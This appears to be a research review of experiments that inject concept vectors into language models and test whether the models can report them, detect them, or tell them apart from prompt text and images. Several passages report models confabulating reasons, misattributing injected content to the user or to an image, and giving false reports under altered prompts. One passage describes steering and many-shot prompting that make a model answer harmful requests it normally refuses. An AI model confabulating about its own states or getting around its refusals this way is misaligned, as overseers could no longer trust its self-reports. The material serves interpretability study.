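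Qwen did sometimes affirm other strange claims after an injection when the question resembled the detection question. Lederman and Mahowald kept the structure of the prompt, including the statement that half the trials are controls, but replaced the claim. In one version, the researcher says he can give the model the feeling of having hands. With an injection at layer 30, at the highest strength, Qwen said it could feel its hands on 29% of trials. In another version, the question is whether Donald Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen said yes on 16.3% of trials at the same setting, and never without an injection. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it affirmed either of these claims at the same layers, so some detection remains. But part of the hit rate seems to come from a tendency to affirm strange claims once an injection has disturbed the model.

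As a further control, the researchers showed the model a transcript in which someone asks a different AI about injected thoughts. They injected the vector into the model as it read this and asked it whether the other AI had received an injection. Detecting a change in its own state would give the model no reason to answer yes about the other AI. At many layers, Qwen and Llama answered yes about as often as they did when asked about themselves.

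At some early layers, Qwen reported injections in itself much more often than in the other AI. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence that the model had direct access to its own states, but they have since withdrawn that reading. The prompt about the other AI was longer because it included a transcript, and an equally long prompt about "yourself" reduced reports by about as much. With a short prompt about another AI, reports rose again, though they often stayed below the rate for the model itself. Prompt length therefore accounts for much of the original difference.

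Nothing in these controls is specific to injections. If a disturbed model tends to affirm whatever unusual event the prompt describes, a passage that disturbs it enough should have the same effect as an injection. That would explain Gemma's false alarms on gaslight trials. Lederman and Mahowald disturbed the models only with injections, so someone would still have to test this by asking about the cow after the passage about sushi.

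### An alarm without content

When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it output "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Qwen's result is partly because it outputs "apple" with 97% probability when given only the instruction "Name a word". Llama rarely does, so the frequency of "apple" among its wrong answers remains unexplained. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong answers were more concrete and more positive than the injected words.

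Lederman and Mahowald infer that detection is content-agnostic. On this view, the model detects that something unusual has happened and then fills in a default word, unless the injection pushes it toward the right one. They compare this with a well-known account of human introspection, in which people sense that something happened in their minds and make up a plausible story about what it was.

The word "apple" is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers told the grading model to be very lenient and count any related word as correct, such as "cold" for "snow". Wrong guesses are therefore unrelated to the injected concept by definition. The models were rarely right even under this rule, which is stronger evidence. Qwen's best rate of correct naming at any layer was 13.9%, while its best detection rate was 53.9%.

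The online replication used a more direct prompt, which named a concept and asked whether it had been injected. The injected concept was either the named one or a very different one. None of the 14 models favored "yes" significantly more when the concepts matched than when they differed.

Lederman and Mahowald also found that Qwen's first word often stated whether it had detected an injection. Wrong guesses about the injected concept came about 12 words in, while correct ones took about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 at layer 35. Their explanation is that the model quickly guesses "apple" unless the injection, which continues while the model writes, has time to change that guess.

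Another of their experiments makes this harder to accept. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before. It mentioned the concept much less often for injections at later layers, but there was no significant difference at layers 20 to 40. The timing results come from layers 20 to 35, where continued steering apparently wasn't needed. Qwen must have kept some information about the concept from the prompt, even if it didn't use that information when deciding to say "yes".

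Detection also depends on which concept is injected. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, with 100 trials for each. The model detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 never. It detected "garlic" in every trial and "mirrors" in none. A mechanism can therefore depend heavily on the injected concept and still produce only a "yes", without identifying the concept.

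An alarm that responds to oddity should also respond to odd text, and Lederman and Mahowald came close to testing this. In their priming experiment, they replaced the model's scripted reply to the instructions, "Ok.", with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." The model then appeared to have answered a researcher's explanation with a single irrelevant word. Without an injection, neither model ever reported an injected thought, so this visible oddity, at least, is not enough on its own to trigger a report. But it is far milder than 18 lines about being obsessed with sushi, and it doesn't try to steer the model.

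The same word had a clear effect when combined with an injection. It raised Qwen's rate of correctly identifying the injected thought by up to 17.7 points, as expected, since the answer was now in the conversation. It also raised detection by up to 11.4 points. Lederman and Mahowald stress that the first effect is larger and conclude that detection and identification are separate processes. The effect on detection is more interesting for the question of prompt manipulations. Text and injection may both contribute to the same detection signal, with one odd word too weak to trigger a report by itself. Alternatively, a model that already has an answer to "what is the thought about?" may be more likely to claim that there is a thought.

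### A signal that doesn't reach the answer

The experiments so far rely mainly on a model's final answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked for information that the final answer leaves out. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read, and its attention heads use them when it processes later tokens. The researchers wrote both sides of a short opening exchange and injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed that exchange. Then they removed the vector and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought. The model had written nothing that could reveal the concept, so any effect had to come from the stored results.

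By default, an injection barely changed the probability of a "yes" answer, which was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the researchers added the document on how a model could introspect, the probability rose to 39.9% on trials with an injection but only to 0.8% on trials without one. Even with both the document and an injection, "no" was still the more likely answer.

Inside the network, the signal is much stronger. The logit lens converts activations at an earlier layer into output probabilities, which the model normally does only as its last step. This gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. The probability of "yes" on injection trials came close to 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in their larger models. On trials where Qwen and Llama denied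 an injection, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used factual questions as a control, and those answers moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. They measured this in probabilities, which can hide shifts here too. Going from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 80. The same increase in odds would take a factual question from 0.01% to about 0.8%, which the researchers would have noticed, but they could have missed it for a question that started much lower. Questions that people often get wrong, such as the one about snakes' eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts they moved more than the question about injected thoughts, so uncertainty explains part of the effect. Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors raised "yes" by 0.24 points on average,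 compared with 21.1 for real concepts.

The stored results also contain information about the concept. The researchers gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and read its preferred number at layer 62. Since the answer is a digit and the vector has been removed, the injection can't produce it just by making the word "death" or "truth" more likely. With the best prompt, the model picked "programming" 99.9% of the time when that was the injected concept, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%. It never picked "cats" or "bread". Overall, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, compared with 3.17 for a perfect score and 0 for guessing.

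This is compatible with the idea of an alarm without content, though it seems to contradict it. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the list shows only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognizes them as effects of an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. They claim that the injected concept stays in the stored results and that later processing reads it to answer. This account is first-order, meaning it doesn't require the model to represent its own state as a state. An alarm and a lingering trace of the concept could together produce everything Pearson-Vogel and colleagues observed.

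A prompt manipulation should leave a trace of the same general kind. If the opening exchange had contained a passage about sushi, the model could have read sushi from the stored results at later tokens and trivially picked it from a list. It is much less obvious whether the hidden "yes" would also rise, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't test this. They note that a model that failed to tell the two interventions apart might still have access to the change but be confused about its source.

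### Features that hold back a "no"

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. They first ruled out the simplest version of the push toward "yes", in which some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that favours agreement. If that were all, then for any two concepts A and B, injecting A − B and injecting B − A could not both trigger a report, because the two vectors point in opposite directions. Among 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, both triggered reports in 23.3% of cases.

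Each layer of a model has attention heads and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The MLP at layer 45 of 62 mattered most for detection. To see what the MLPs compute, the researchers used transcoders, which are trained separately to approximate an MLP with many simpler features. They labeled each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

The model answers "No" by default, and an injection has to suppress that default before the model reports it. The researchers found a group of features, called gate features, that promote the answer "No". These features are most active when there is no injection and become less active as an injection grows stronger. When the researchers reset the top 200 to their values from a control trial, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the values from an injection trial into a run without an injection, the model reported one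 up to 25.1% of the time.

A very large number of weaker features in the layers just after the injection reduce the gates' activity. Macar and colleagues call these features evidence carriers. Some are specific to a concept, such as one for "granite" that responds to geological terms. Others respond to interjections and informal changes of subject. No small set of carriers makes much difference, but removing all the carriers for the most important gate roughly doubled its activity. The researchers describe this mechanism as distributed anomaly detection, in which each carrier covers one kind of deviation and the gates add up the evidence.

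This mechanism develops late in training. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B released versions from every stage, so Macar and colleagues could test each one. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the model's hit rate was 11.5 points below its false alarm rate. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a model sees a better and a worse answer to the same request and learns to favour the better one. After this stage, the hit rate was 9.8 points above the false alarm rate. The researchers repeated DPO with their own variations and got a difference of 14.4 points, which fell to about zero when they shuffled which answer counted as better. The subject of the examples hardly mattered, and pairs about mathematics alone gave a difference of 7.8 points. It is unknown why comparing answers to ordinary requests should make a model better at reporting injections.

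Macar and colleagues also showed that Gemma can detect injections far better than it normally does. They trained a single vector that is added to the output of one MLP on every trial, with or without an injection. On 100 concepts not used in training, it raised detection by 74.7 points with no false alarms. It helped even when the injection was at a later layer than the vector, so it probably makes the model more likely to report a signal that already exists. But the training examples only taught the model to say yes and name the concept when there was an injection, and to say no when there wasn't. They did nothing to discourage it from saying yes to a prompt manipulation.

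A prompt manipulation would probably activate this circuit. The carriers were labeled using text, so the feature for geological terms responds to passages about rocks as well as to an injected "granite" vector. A passage that repeatedly brings up sushi should activate many carriers at once and might suppress the gates. Macar and colleagues' main experiments vary the vector, the question's wording and the dialogue format, but none adds a passage that emphasizes a topic.

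The researchers normally numbered their trials from 1 to 10. They discovered by accident that when the prompt said "Trial 30" instead, the model reliably reported an injected thought about apples. Text alone can therefore produce a false report, even when the text has nothing to do with any concept. The researchers don't say whether it does so by reducing the gates' activity.

### Heads that gate a report and heads that locate the injection

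Zou and colleagues studied attention heads using their task with ten candidate words, in which the model either names the position of the injection or answers "none". The task suits the study of attention heads because information about the injection has to travel from one word to the end of the prompt. They compared each injection trial with a run of the same text without an injection, and copied the outputs of selected heads from one run to the other.

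In each of three models, they found 32 heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of the model's heads, that influence whether it reports a position at all. They call these gate heads. The table shows the effect of replacing the gate heads' outputs, averaged over six sets of answer labels.

| Model | "None" on injection trials | With gate heads from a clean run | Position reported on clean runs | With gate heads from an injection trial |
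|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 81.5% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 60.7% | 37.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 80.7% | 12.2% | 62.6% |

One or two heads in a later layer, the router heads, determine which position the model names. To separate the two roles, the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position on 3% to 5%. When the gate heads had their clean values, giving the router heads a location mostly failed to restore the reports. A model can therefore represent an injection's location internally and still answer "none", much as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model internally represented a "yes" that it didn't give as its answer.

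When injected with random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, the models reported a position about as often as they did with no injection, or less often. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against an anomaly detector that responds to any large disturbance. Size wasn't the main factor among real concepts either. The concepts that models located well changed the gate heads' inputs only slightly more than the others did, but the heads picked up those changes much better.

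Of these studies, the researchers' text control comes closest to testing whether words can trigger a localization mechanism. When they inserted a word into the text and injected nothing, the models located the word on at most 11% of trials, and they did not consistently locate the concept's word more often than a random one. However, the researchers scored only correct locations and didn't record what the gate heads did.

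The injection settings may explain why the word and the vector had such different effects. Zou and colleagues injected at one of the first four layers, with a vector three to six times as long as the activation already there. Unlike a random vector, the result is still recognizable as a concept, but it is far stronger than anything a single word produces. The gate heads may respond to this combination of a recognizable concept and unusual strength. Repeating "sushi" in line after line might come closer to producing that combination than writing the word once.

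Researchers could check this with existing tools. Macar and colleagues found their gates in Gemma 3 27B, the same model that gave false alarms on gaslight trials, and the transcoders they used are public. If the passage about sushi suppresses those gates, then both interventions produce reports through the same mechanism, and researchers can't tell from the resulting "yes" which one took place. If the gates stay active, Gemma must be producing its false reports through some other mechanism.

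## Can models keep injected content apart from what they read or see?

Telling an injection from a prompt manipulation is a case of source monitoring, which means working out where a piece of content came from. In 1981, the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye gave the name reality monitoring to one form of this ability, telling what one has perceived from what one has imagined. In the theory that grew out of their work, people have to infer where a memory came from, because memories carry no label for their source. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, describes the cues they use. Perceived events leave more sensory detail, while imagined events leave more traces of the mental work that produced them. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, found that people judged the source of things they had heard less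 accurately than the source of things they had seen.

Nothing in an injected vector marks it as injected. A model that reports one may be inferring from cues where it came from, and experiments differ in the cues they provide.

### Words a model received and words it made up

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested source monitoring in six models from the Gemma and Llama families, without injections. On some trials, the model received two words and had to copy the second. On others, it received only the first word and had to make up the second. In both cases, it then had to say whether the second word was external (supplied) or internal (its own).

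When the question came right away, all six models recognised their own words every time. This doesn't require any inner sense of authorship, since the exchange was still in view. Accuracy on supplied words varied much more, from 48% for Gemma 3 12B to 100% for Llama-3.3-70B when each step had its own turn in the conversation. The best predictor of an error was whether the model had miscopied the word earlier.

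In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before the first question about sources. Average accuracy fell to 48% on their own words, compared with 66% on supplied words and 50% for guessing. Without feedback, the models called their own words supplied 62% of the time. People often make a similar mistake in studies with similar word pairs, taking imagined words for perceived ones. In most of the models, though, d′, which measures how well they told the two sources apart, was close to zero, so the errors reflected a general preference for the answer "external". Llama-3.3-70B was the clear exception, with a d′ of about 2 after 10 pairs.

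After the shorter feedback block, Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −0.95, which means that it still distinguished the two sources but swapped their labels. A model can therefore score low on a source question even when it is sensitive to the source.

The conversation presumably still showed who wrote each word, unless the software had cut off the beginning (the researchers left the context length at its default). If so, the models made mistakes even though the evidence was in their context, as Singh and colleagues' models did on gaslight trials.

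### Naming a thought while repeating a sentence

Lindsey considered whether an injection might make a model hallucinate text. Concept vectors come from a model's activations on text, so later layers might process an injected "bread" vector as if the word "bread" were in the prompt.

To test this, he showed Claude models a short sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and injected the vector for an unrelated word at the sentence's tokens. Using the same sentence and injection, he asked the model in one run what word it thought about when it read the sentence, and in another run to repeat the sentence. Both prompts told it to answer immediately.

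Lindsey used 50 combinations of sentence and word, at five injection strengths. To score the first task, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the word closest to the model's answer from a list of ten that included the injected word, so guessing would score 10%. In the second task, the model had to repeat the sentence word for word. The model got credit for a combination only if it passed both tasks.

All the models in this experiment did well above chance at their best layer and strength, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best. In Opus 4.1, the best layer was again about two thirds of the way through the network, and only intermediate strengths worked. Lindsey left out the versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 trained to avoid refusals because they didn't follow the answer format. The Opus models also did much worse without the words "Answer immediately". He therefore treats the result as proof that the ability exists,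 but not that it is general.

He doesn't find the result especially surprising. The model may use attention heads in early layers to repeat the line and heads in later layers to answer the question about thoughts. An injection two thirds of the way up wouldn't affect the early heads, because it leaves the sentence's activations in all the lower layers unchanged. Alternatively, the two kinds of information may occupy different directions in the same layers.

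So an injection doesn't have to overwrite the text. But the experiment doesn't test whether a model knows where each piece of content came from, because each question already directs it to one source. One of Lindsey's sentences is "Fresh bread was baking in the oven." A model that read it without an injection would probably say it thought of bread. A model that read about the clock with "bread" injected would probably say the same, even though its answer came from the injection rather than the text.

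Models can also fail to keep injected content apart from what they read. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, models with edited internal states misquoted the user's request in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic, and they sometimes attributed the injected topic to the user.

### Taking credit for an inserted word

In prefilling, a developer writes part of a model's answer and the model continues from there. Lindsey used prefilling to test how a model judges the origin of a visible word. He again asked what word came to mind on reading a sentence, but he prefilled the answer with a random word, such as "bread". Then he asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

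The models usually called the inserted word an accident, which was correct in that the word wasn't theirs. But when Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector at the sentence's tokens, before the inserted word, Opus 4.1 became more likely to say it had meant the word. It also made up reasons why the word had come to mind. In one example, it took back its explanation because the explanation seemed too strange.

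Lindsey didn't get the same effect when injecting an unrelated concept, or when injecting the "bread" vector during the follow-up question, so both the concept and the timing mattered. Disavowals dropped most in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and many of the other models showed a smaller drop. These figures are each model's largest drop across all layers and strengths, so they probably overstate the effect somewhat.

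Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word with an earlier "intention", a prediction of what it was about to say, which it computed while reading the sentence. The injection would change the model's verdict by planting a false intention. In Opus 4.1, injecting slightly past the middle of the network had the strongest effect, and injecting at the layer that had worked best in the other experiments had none. This suggests that the model uses different mechanisms to check its intentions and to report injected thoughts.

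Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve intentions, is that the injection makes the sentence seem partly about bread, so that "bread" becomes a reasonable response to it. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence, but his earlier experiment showed that a model can do that while an injected word affects its other answers. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher could insert "bread" after the sentence about the oven, with no injection. If the model claimed the word just as readily, the text and the injection would be affecting its judgment in the same way.

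Under either explanation, the injection made the models worse at judging where the word came from. They treated the extra "bread" signal as support for the claim that the word was their own, rather than as a sign of interference.

A model can also disown inserted text because of its style. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9% to 35% of inserted answers that went against its preferences, and none of its own answers. A mismatch in style was one of the main cues.

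### Pictures and injected concepts

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text. An encoder converts each picture into tokens, which the language model processes along with the words. Researchers can therefore compare an injected concept with something shown in a picture.

In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models of 4 to 35 billion parameters could tell an injected concept from the content of an image. They tell the model in the prompt that a researcher may inject thoughts and that "an injected thought is separate from the image you are shown". The model then fills in three fields: SEEN for the main object in the image, INJECTED for whether a thought was injected (yes or no), and THOUGHT for the injected concept.

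The picture and the injection varied independently. A model might get a plain gray image with "dog" injected, or a picture of a laptop with "airplane" injected. In the main experiment, the researchers added the vector only at the tokens that opened the model's answer and those it then wrote, so the injected concept was absent from both the picture and the question. A trial counted as correct if the model reported an injection, named the concept under THOUGHT and didn't name it under SEEN.

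With a gray image, Gemma-3-27B got 34.7% of 150 injection trials right. It reported an injection on 3 of 972 trials without one (0.3%), and never when the researchers injected a random vector of the same relative length. When they asked about injected thoughts, Gemma gave the exact concept word 31.3% of the time. With the same injections, it gave that word 3.3% of the time when they asked for the first word that came to mind and didn't mention injected thoughts, so steering alone doesn't explain its success.

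None of the other models showed this advantage. Four of them named the concept less often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for any word, and LLaVA-1.5-7B didn't follow the second prompt. Qwen3-VL-8B reported an injection on 61% of injection trials but gave the exact word on only 3.3%. Lederman and Mahowald describe a similar pattern, in which models detect an injection without identifying its content.

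Gemma scored 34.7% when it had nothing to look at, but only 2.7% when the picture showed an unrelated object. It usually named the object correctly, but reported an injection on only 15.3% of trials, down from 44.7%. Real photographs had a similar effect.

To find out where in the network this happens, the researchers replaced the picture's activations, from a chosen layer onward, with those of a gray image. Starting at layer 5 or 15 brought the score back to about 33%. Starting at layer 25 or later left it below 3%, and Gemma then reported seeing the injected concept on 69% to 77% of trials. One explanation is that by layer 25 the model has encoded that there is an object to name, and it names the injected concept once the real object is gone.

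### When Gemma reports a thought as something it saw

Even with a gray image, Gemma sometimes listed the injected concept under SEEN. It never did so at half the standard injection strength, but it did on 22.7% of trials at the standard strength and on 51% at twice the standard strength.

People seem to make a similar mistake. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) asked people to imagine a striped pattern while watching flickering noise. On the last trial, a faint real pattern gradually appeared. When it matched the one they were imagining, 41% judged it real, compared with 25% when it didn't. In a second experiment with no real pattern, people who wrongly thought they had seen one reported more vivid imagery. Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that imagined and perceived signals mix, and that people take the mixture for reality once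 it is strong enough.

Gemma's answers fit this account, but they might also arise because a strong vector makes the concept's word more likely everywhere and SEEN is the first field the model fills in. Moving SEEN to the end reduced these reports only from 22.7% to 17.3% at the standard strength, so field order explains little of the effect at that strength, though it might explain more at higher ones.

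Where a concept is injected also affects what the model reports. The researchers made a second set of vectors from pictures and injected them at the image tokens. At layer 21 of 62, Gemma reported seeing the concept on 47% to 49% of trials and reported an injection on 0% to 2%. When the researchers injected concepts inside the encoder, Gemma reported seeing them on up to 43% of trials and never reported an injection.

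Gemma reported an injection on up to 46% of trials when random vectors were added at the image's tokens, though at that setting they were four times as strong as the concept vectors at the standard strength. Vectors made from words had about the same effect as random ones at high strength, and Gemma didn't name their concepts in either field. It seems to attribute a change to the picture when the change resembles something a picture could produce.

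This strengthens the objection that the injections in the three-way test were too close to the input. Picture vectors injected at the image's tokens produced reports of seeing the concept at layers 5 to 21, but not at layers 29 or 37, after information had finished passing from the image to the text. A model may tend to mistake a change for input if the change is made while the model is still processing its input.

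The same confusion occurs when nobody asks the model about its thoughts. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma for one-sentence captions of 108 photographs while they injected a representation of an object that wasn't in the photograph at the image's tokens. Gemma mentioned that object in 87% of the captions, and never without an injection. In one example, it described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra.

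### How the wording changes the reported source

Gemma's score of 34.7% also depended on how the prompt was written. Removing one sentence, which stated that injected thoughts are separate from the image, lowered the score to 10% and raised the share of trials on which Gemma reported seeing the concept from 23% to 65%. The score fell to zero when INJECTED came before SEEN, and also when the prompt used an introduction adapted from Lindsey's. With that introduction, Gemma reported seeing the concept on 52% of trials.

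These two zeros have different causes. At layer 45, which also mattered most in Macar and colleagues' study, the researchers found a direction that separates injection trials on which Gemma leans toward "yes" from those on which it leans toward "no". With INJECTED first, adding this direction raised the score from zero to 38.7%, so Gemma had the information but hadn't reported it. With the introduction adapted from Lindsey's, adding the same direction raised "yes" answers to 39% but correct trials only to 2.7%, and Gemma still reported seeing the concept on 49% of trials. Here it had attributed the concept to the wrong source, and making it more likely to report an injection didn't correct this.

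Paraphrasing the prompt also produced false reports. Gemma then reported an injected thought on 93% of pictures of objects when there was no injection. It named associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. InternVL3.5-8B did the same with the standard prompt, on all 150 pictures of objects but not on the gray image.

These reports are the closest parallel to Gemma's false alarms on gaslight trials. In both cases, the model reports an idea as injected when it came from the input. Here, the input was only an ordinary picture of an apple.

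### What the model can check

The experiments contrast different sources, and they differ in how much a model could work out from the input alone.

| Experiment | Possible sources | What the input can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way test | Injection, prompt manipulation or neither | Whether the prompt contains a manipulation |
| Repeating a sentence and naming a thought | The question specifies the source | The sentence, but not the thought |
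| Inserted word | The model's own intention or an accident | Only how well the word fits the sentence |
| Word pairs | Supplied or made up by the model | The source of every word, while the exchange is in view |
| Picture and injected concept | Seen, injected or both | Whether the picture shows the concept |

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' version of Lindsey's prefill experiment shows how much such evidence can matter. They showed Gemma a picture, asked it to name the main object, wrote its answer for it, and then asked whether it had intended that answer. Gemma accepted correct answers 97% of the time and rejected wrong ones 99% of the time. Even when they injected the concept for the wrong answer beforehand, Gemma accepted that answer at most 1.3% of the time. The comparison with Claude is loose because the models differ, but Gemma could check the answer against the picture, while Lindsey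 asked Claude which word came to mind, a question with no correct answer.

The picture is reliable evidence only if the injection doesn't change the image's activations, as when the researchers inject at the answer's tokens. An injection at the image's tokens changes the model's only access to the picture. When Gemma reports a pizza after such an injection, it may be describing its input accurately as far as it can tell.

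Under the standard prompt, Gemma partly distinguished seen objects from injected ones. With no injection, it correctly named 147 of 150 pictured objects and almost never reported a thought. With an injection and a gray image, it classified the concept correctly more often than it reported seeing it. But it could do this without recognising a change to its activations, by classifying a concept as injected whenever the picture doesn't show it.

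That shortcut should also work when the picture shows a laptop and the injected concept is "airplane". Gemma nearly always failed such trials with injections at layer 37, where it had done best with a gray image. With injections at layer 33, a visible object barely affected detection, which stayed at about 45%. But Gemma correctly named both the object and the injected concept on only 9% of those trials. Even with a gray image, it got only 8% right at that layer.

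## Do a prompt and an injected vector leave different traces inside the model?

A model may confuse an injected concept with something it read because it misses a difference between the two internal states, or because there is no difference. After an injection, the later layers work only from the residual streams they receive. If a prompt with no injection produced the same streams at every token, the model would answer both trials with the same probabilities, and no training or rewording could change that. A match at a single token wouldn't be enough, because attention heads could still use information from the other tokens, including any passage about sushi.

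Singh and colleagues say in a footnote to the first version of their paper that there are very likely always some prompts that induce hidden states similar to injected ones, so it is unclear whether models could tell the two apart in general. Whether they are right depends partly on what "similar" means. It also helps to ask separately whether the states differ, whether an outside classifier could sort them, and whether the model itself uses the difference.

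### Exact matches almost never happen

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces the activations that steering produces. Intuitively, prompts are made of discrete tokens, so they can reach only isolated points in activation space. For a prompt to reproduce a steered activation, adding the vector would have to land exactly on one of these points, and nearly all of the space lies between them.

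The proof compares a steered prompt with any other prompt. Let r be the activation at some token of the steered prompt before the vector v is added, and let r′ be an activation that the other prompt produces. Both depend on the model's weights, Θ. The squared distance between the two states is

g(Θ) = ‖r′ − (r + v)‖²

and it is zero only if they match. In models built from sufficiently smooth functions, g is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues therefore need to find just one setting of the weights for which g isn't zero. A model with randomly drawn starting weights then has probability zero of producing a match, and this remains true after any finite number of training steps.

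The theorem covers difference-in-means vectors if each average includes at least two prompts. With only one prompt on each side, an exact match is possible. If the vector is the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate", adding it at strength 1 to the activation for "Hate" gives exactly the activation for "Love". Even if someone picks a vector to force such a match at one token, the states almost surely diverge at the next. Singh and colleagues' vectors use only one activation per noun, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them, though a similar argument would probably work.

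The theorem also ignores the fact that computers round numbers. An activation in Llama-3.1-70B has 8,192 entries, or 131,072 bits at 16 bits per entry, while a token of text carries about 17 bits. Prompts of 8,000 tokens therefore outnumber the possible activations at a single token, so some of them must produce the same activation there. This argument does not extend to the activations across a whole sequence, because each extra token adds about 17 bits of text but 131,072 bits of activation to match at each layer.

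Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that would reproduce a given set of activations in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token every time with steered ones. When the researchers instead chose the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, even at high steering strengths, and it produced ordinary unsteered answers.

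This search considers only prompts of the same length, so the researchers also tried adding text before the prompt. They steered a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, then tried to get the same result by adding up to 64 examples of such requests being answered. This often worked with 32 or more examples, but the activations moved further from the steered ones as they added more.

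None of this refutes the footnote, which is about similar states rather than identical ones. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Some near matches are trivial, since a very weak injection barely changes the activations that the same prompt produces without it. A more useful question is whether a passage about sushi can produce activations so close to those from a sushi injection that later layers process them the same way. Answering it requires measuring the distance between the two sets of activations.

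### Prompts act on some tokens and barely on others

Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a steering prompt changes a model's activations at each token. They had the model write an answer with the steering prompt in place, ran the same answer through the model without that prompt, and subtracted the activations. The prompt's effect would look like an ordinary injection if the difference had the same direction and size at every token.

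The sizes are very uneven. In Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt asking for sycophancy changed the activations a lot at some tokens of the answer and barely at others. An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte replaced that constant amount with one that depends on the current activation h:

h ← h + α λ(h) z, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

Here z is the steering direction and α sets the overall strength. The learned parameters w and b determine at which tokens the vector applies. If w · h + b is negative, the model's activation at that token does not change. One reason to expect this form to work is that how much information attention heads draw from the steering prompt depends on a dot product involving the current token's activation.

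They trained these token-specific vectors to imitate the activations under a prompt, and compared them with constant vectors on personality traits such as sycophancy. At one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, and at the same level of coherence, a difference-in-means vector scored 46 out of 100 for expressing the trait. A constant vector trained to imitate the prompt scored 79, and a token-specific one scored 91. When they steered at all layers, constant vectors did about as well as token-specific ones. On a benchmark of 500 concepts per model, all-layer token-specific steering beat prompting in both models tested, with scores of 0.87 against 0.73 and 1.12 against 1.08 on a scale from 0 to 2. It did not consistently beat prompting on instructions about format, some of which apparently change the activations in ways a single direction can't capture.

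For the three-way test, the most useful measurement is how far each kind of steering leaves the model from its prompted state. Heyman and Vandeputte divide that distance by the size of the prompt's own effect, so an unsteered model scores 1. Methods that steer at one layer scored above 1 at that layer, so the injection left the activations further from the prompted state than they were without steering. A few layers later the score fell below 1, as the later layers had partly turned an unfamiliar state into something like the prompted one.

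The difference between the two traces is largest at the layer where the vector is added and shrinks in later layers. This makes the difference harder for the model to report, since the mechanisms that produce the report are in those later layers.

From layer 10 onwards, their trained all-layer vectors came closer to the prompted state than other prompts asking for the same trait did. A carefully made injection can therefore resemble a prompt more than a paraphrase of that prompt does. This result comes about as close as any of the measurements to what worries Singh and colleagues, but the experiment starts from a prompt and builds an injection to match it, and it covers only the tokens of the answer.

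### How large the change is

An injected vector can also stand out by being much larger than the difference a change of prompt makes. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave a Llama model ten examples of English words translated into Spanish, followed by a word to translate. In a second prompt, they shuffled the translations among the examples, which kept the same words but hid the task. At the final token, the activations from the two prompts typically differed by a vector of length 0.78. The steering vector that restored the translations had a length of 20.2, about 26 times as long. For a Qwen model turning verbs into the past tense, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the difference between prompts.

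The vectors did almost nothing when the researchers shrank them to natural size. Copying the activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled one at that layer also did almost nothing, but copying activations at that layer and every later one worked on all 64 test prompts. A prompt seems to influence the model in many small steps, with later layers drawing more information from the text, while an injection at one point has to be far larger to produce the same answer. These results come from two settings that the researchers chose because steering worked well there, so an injected sushi vector could be less extreme.

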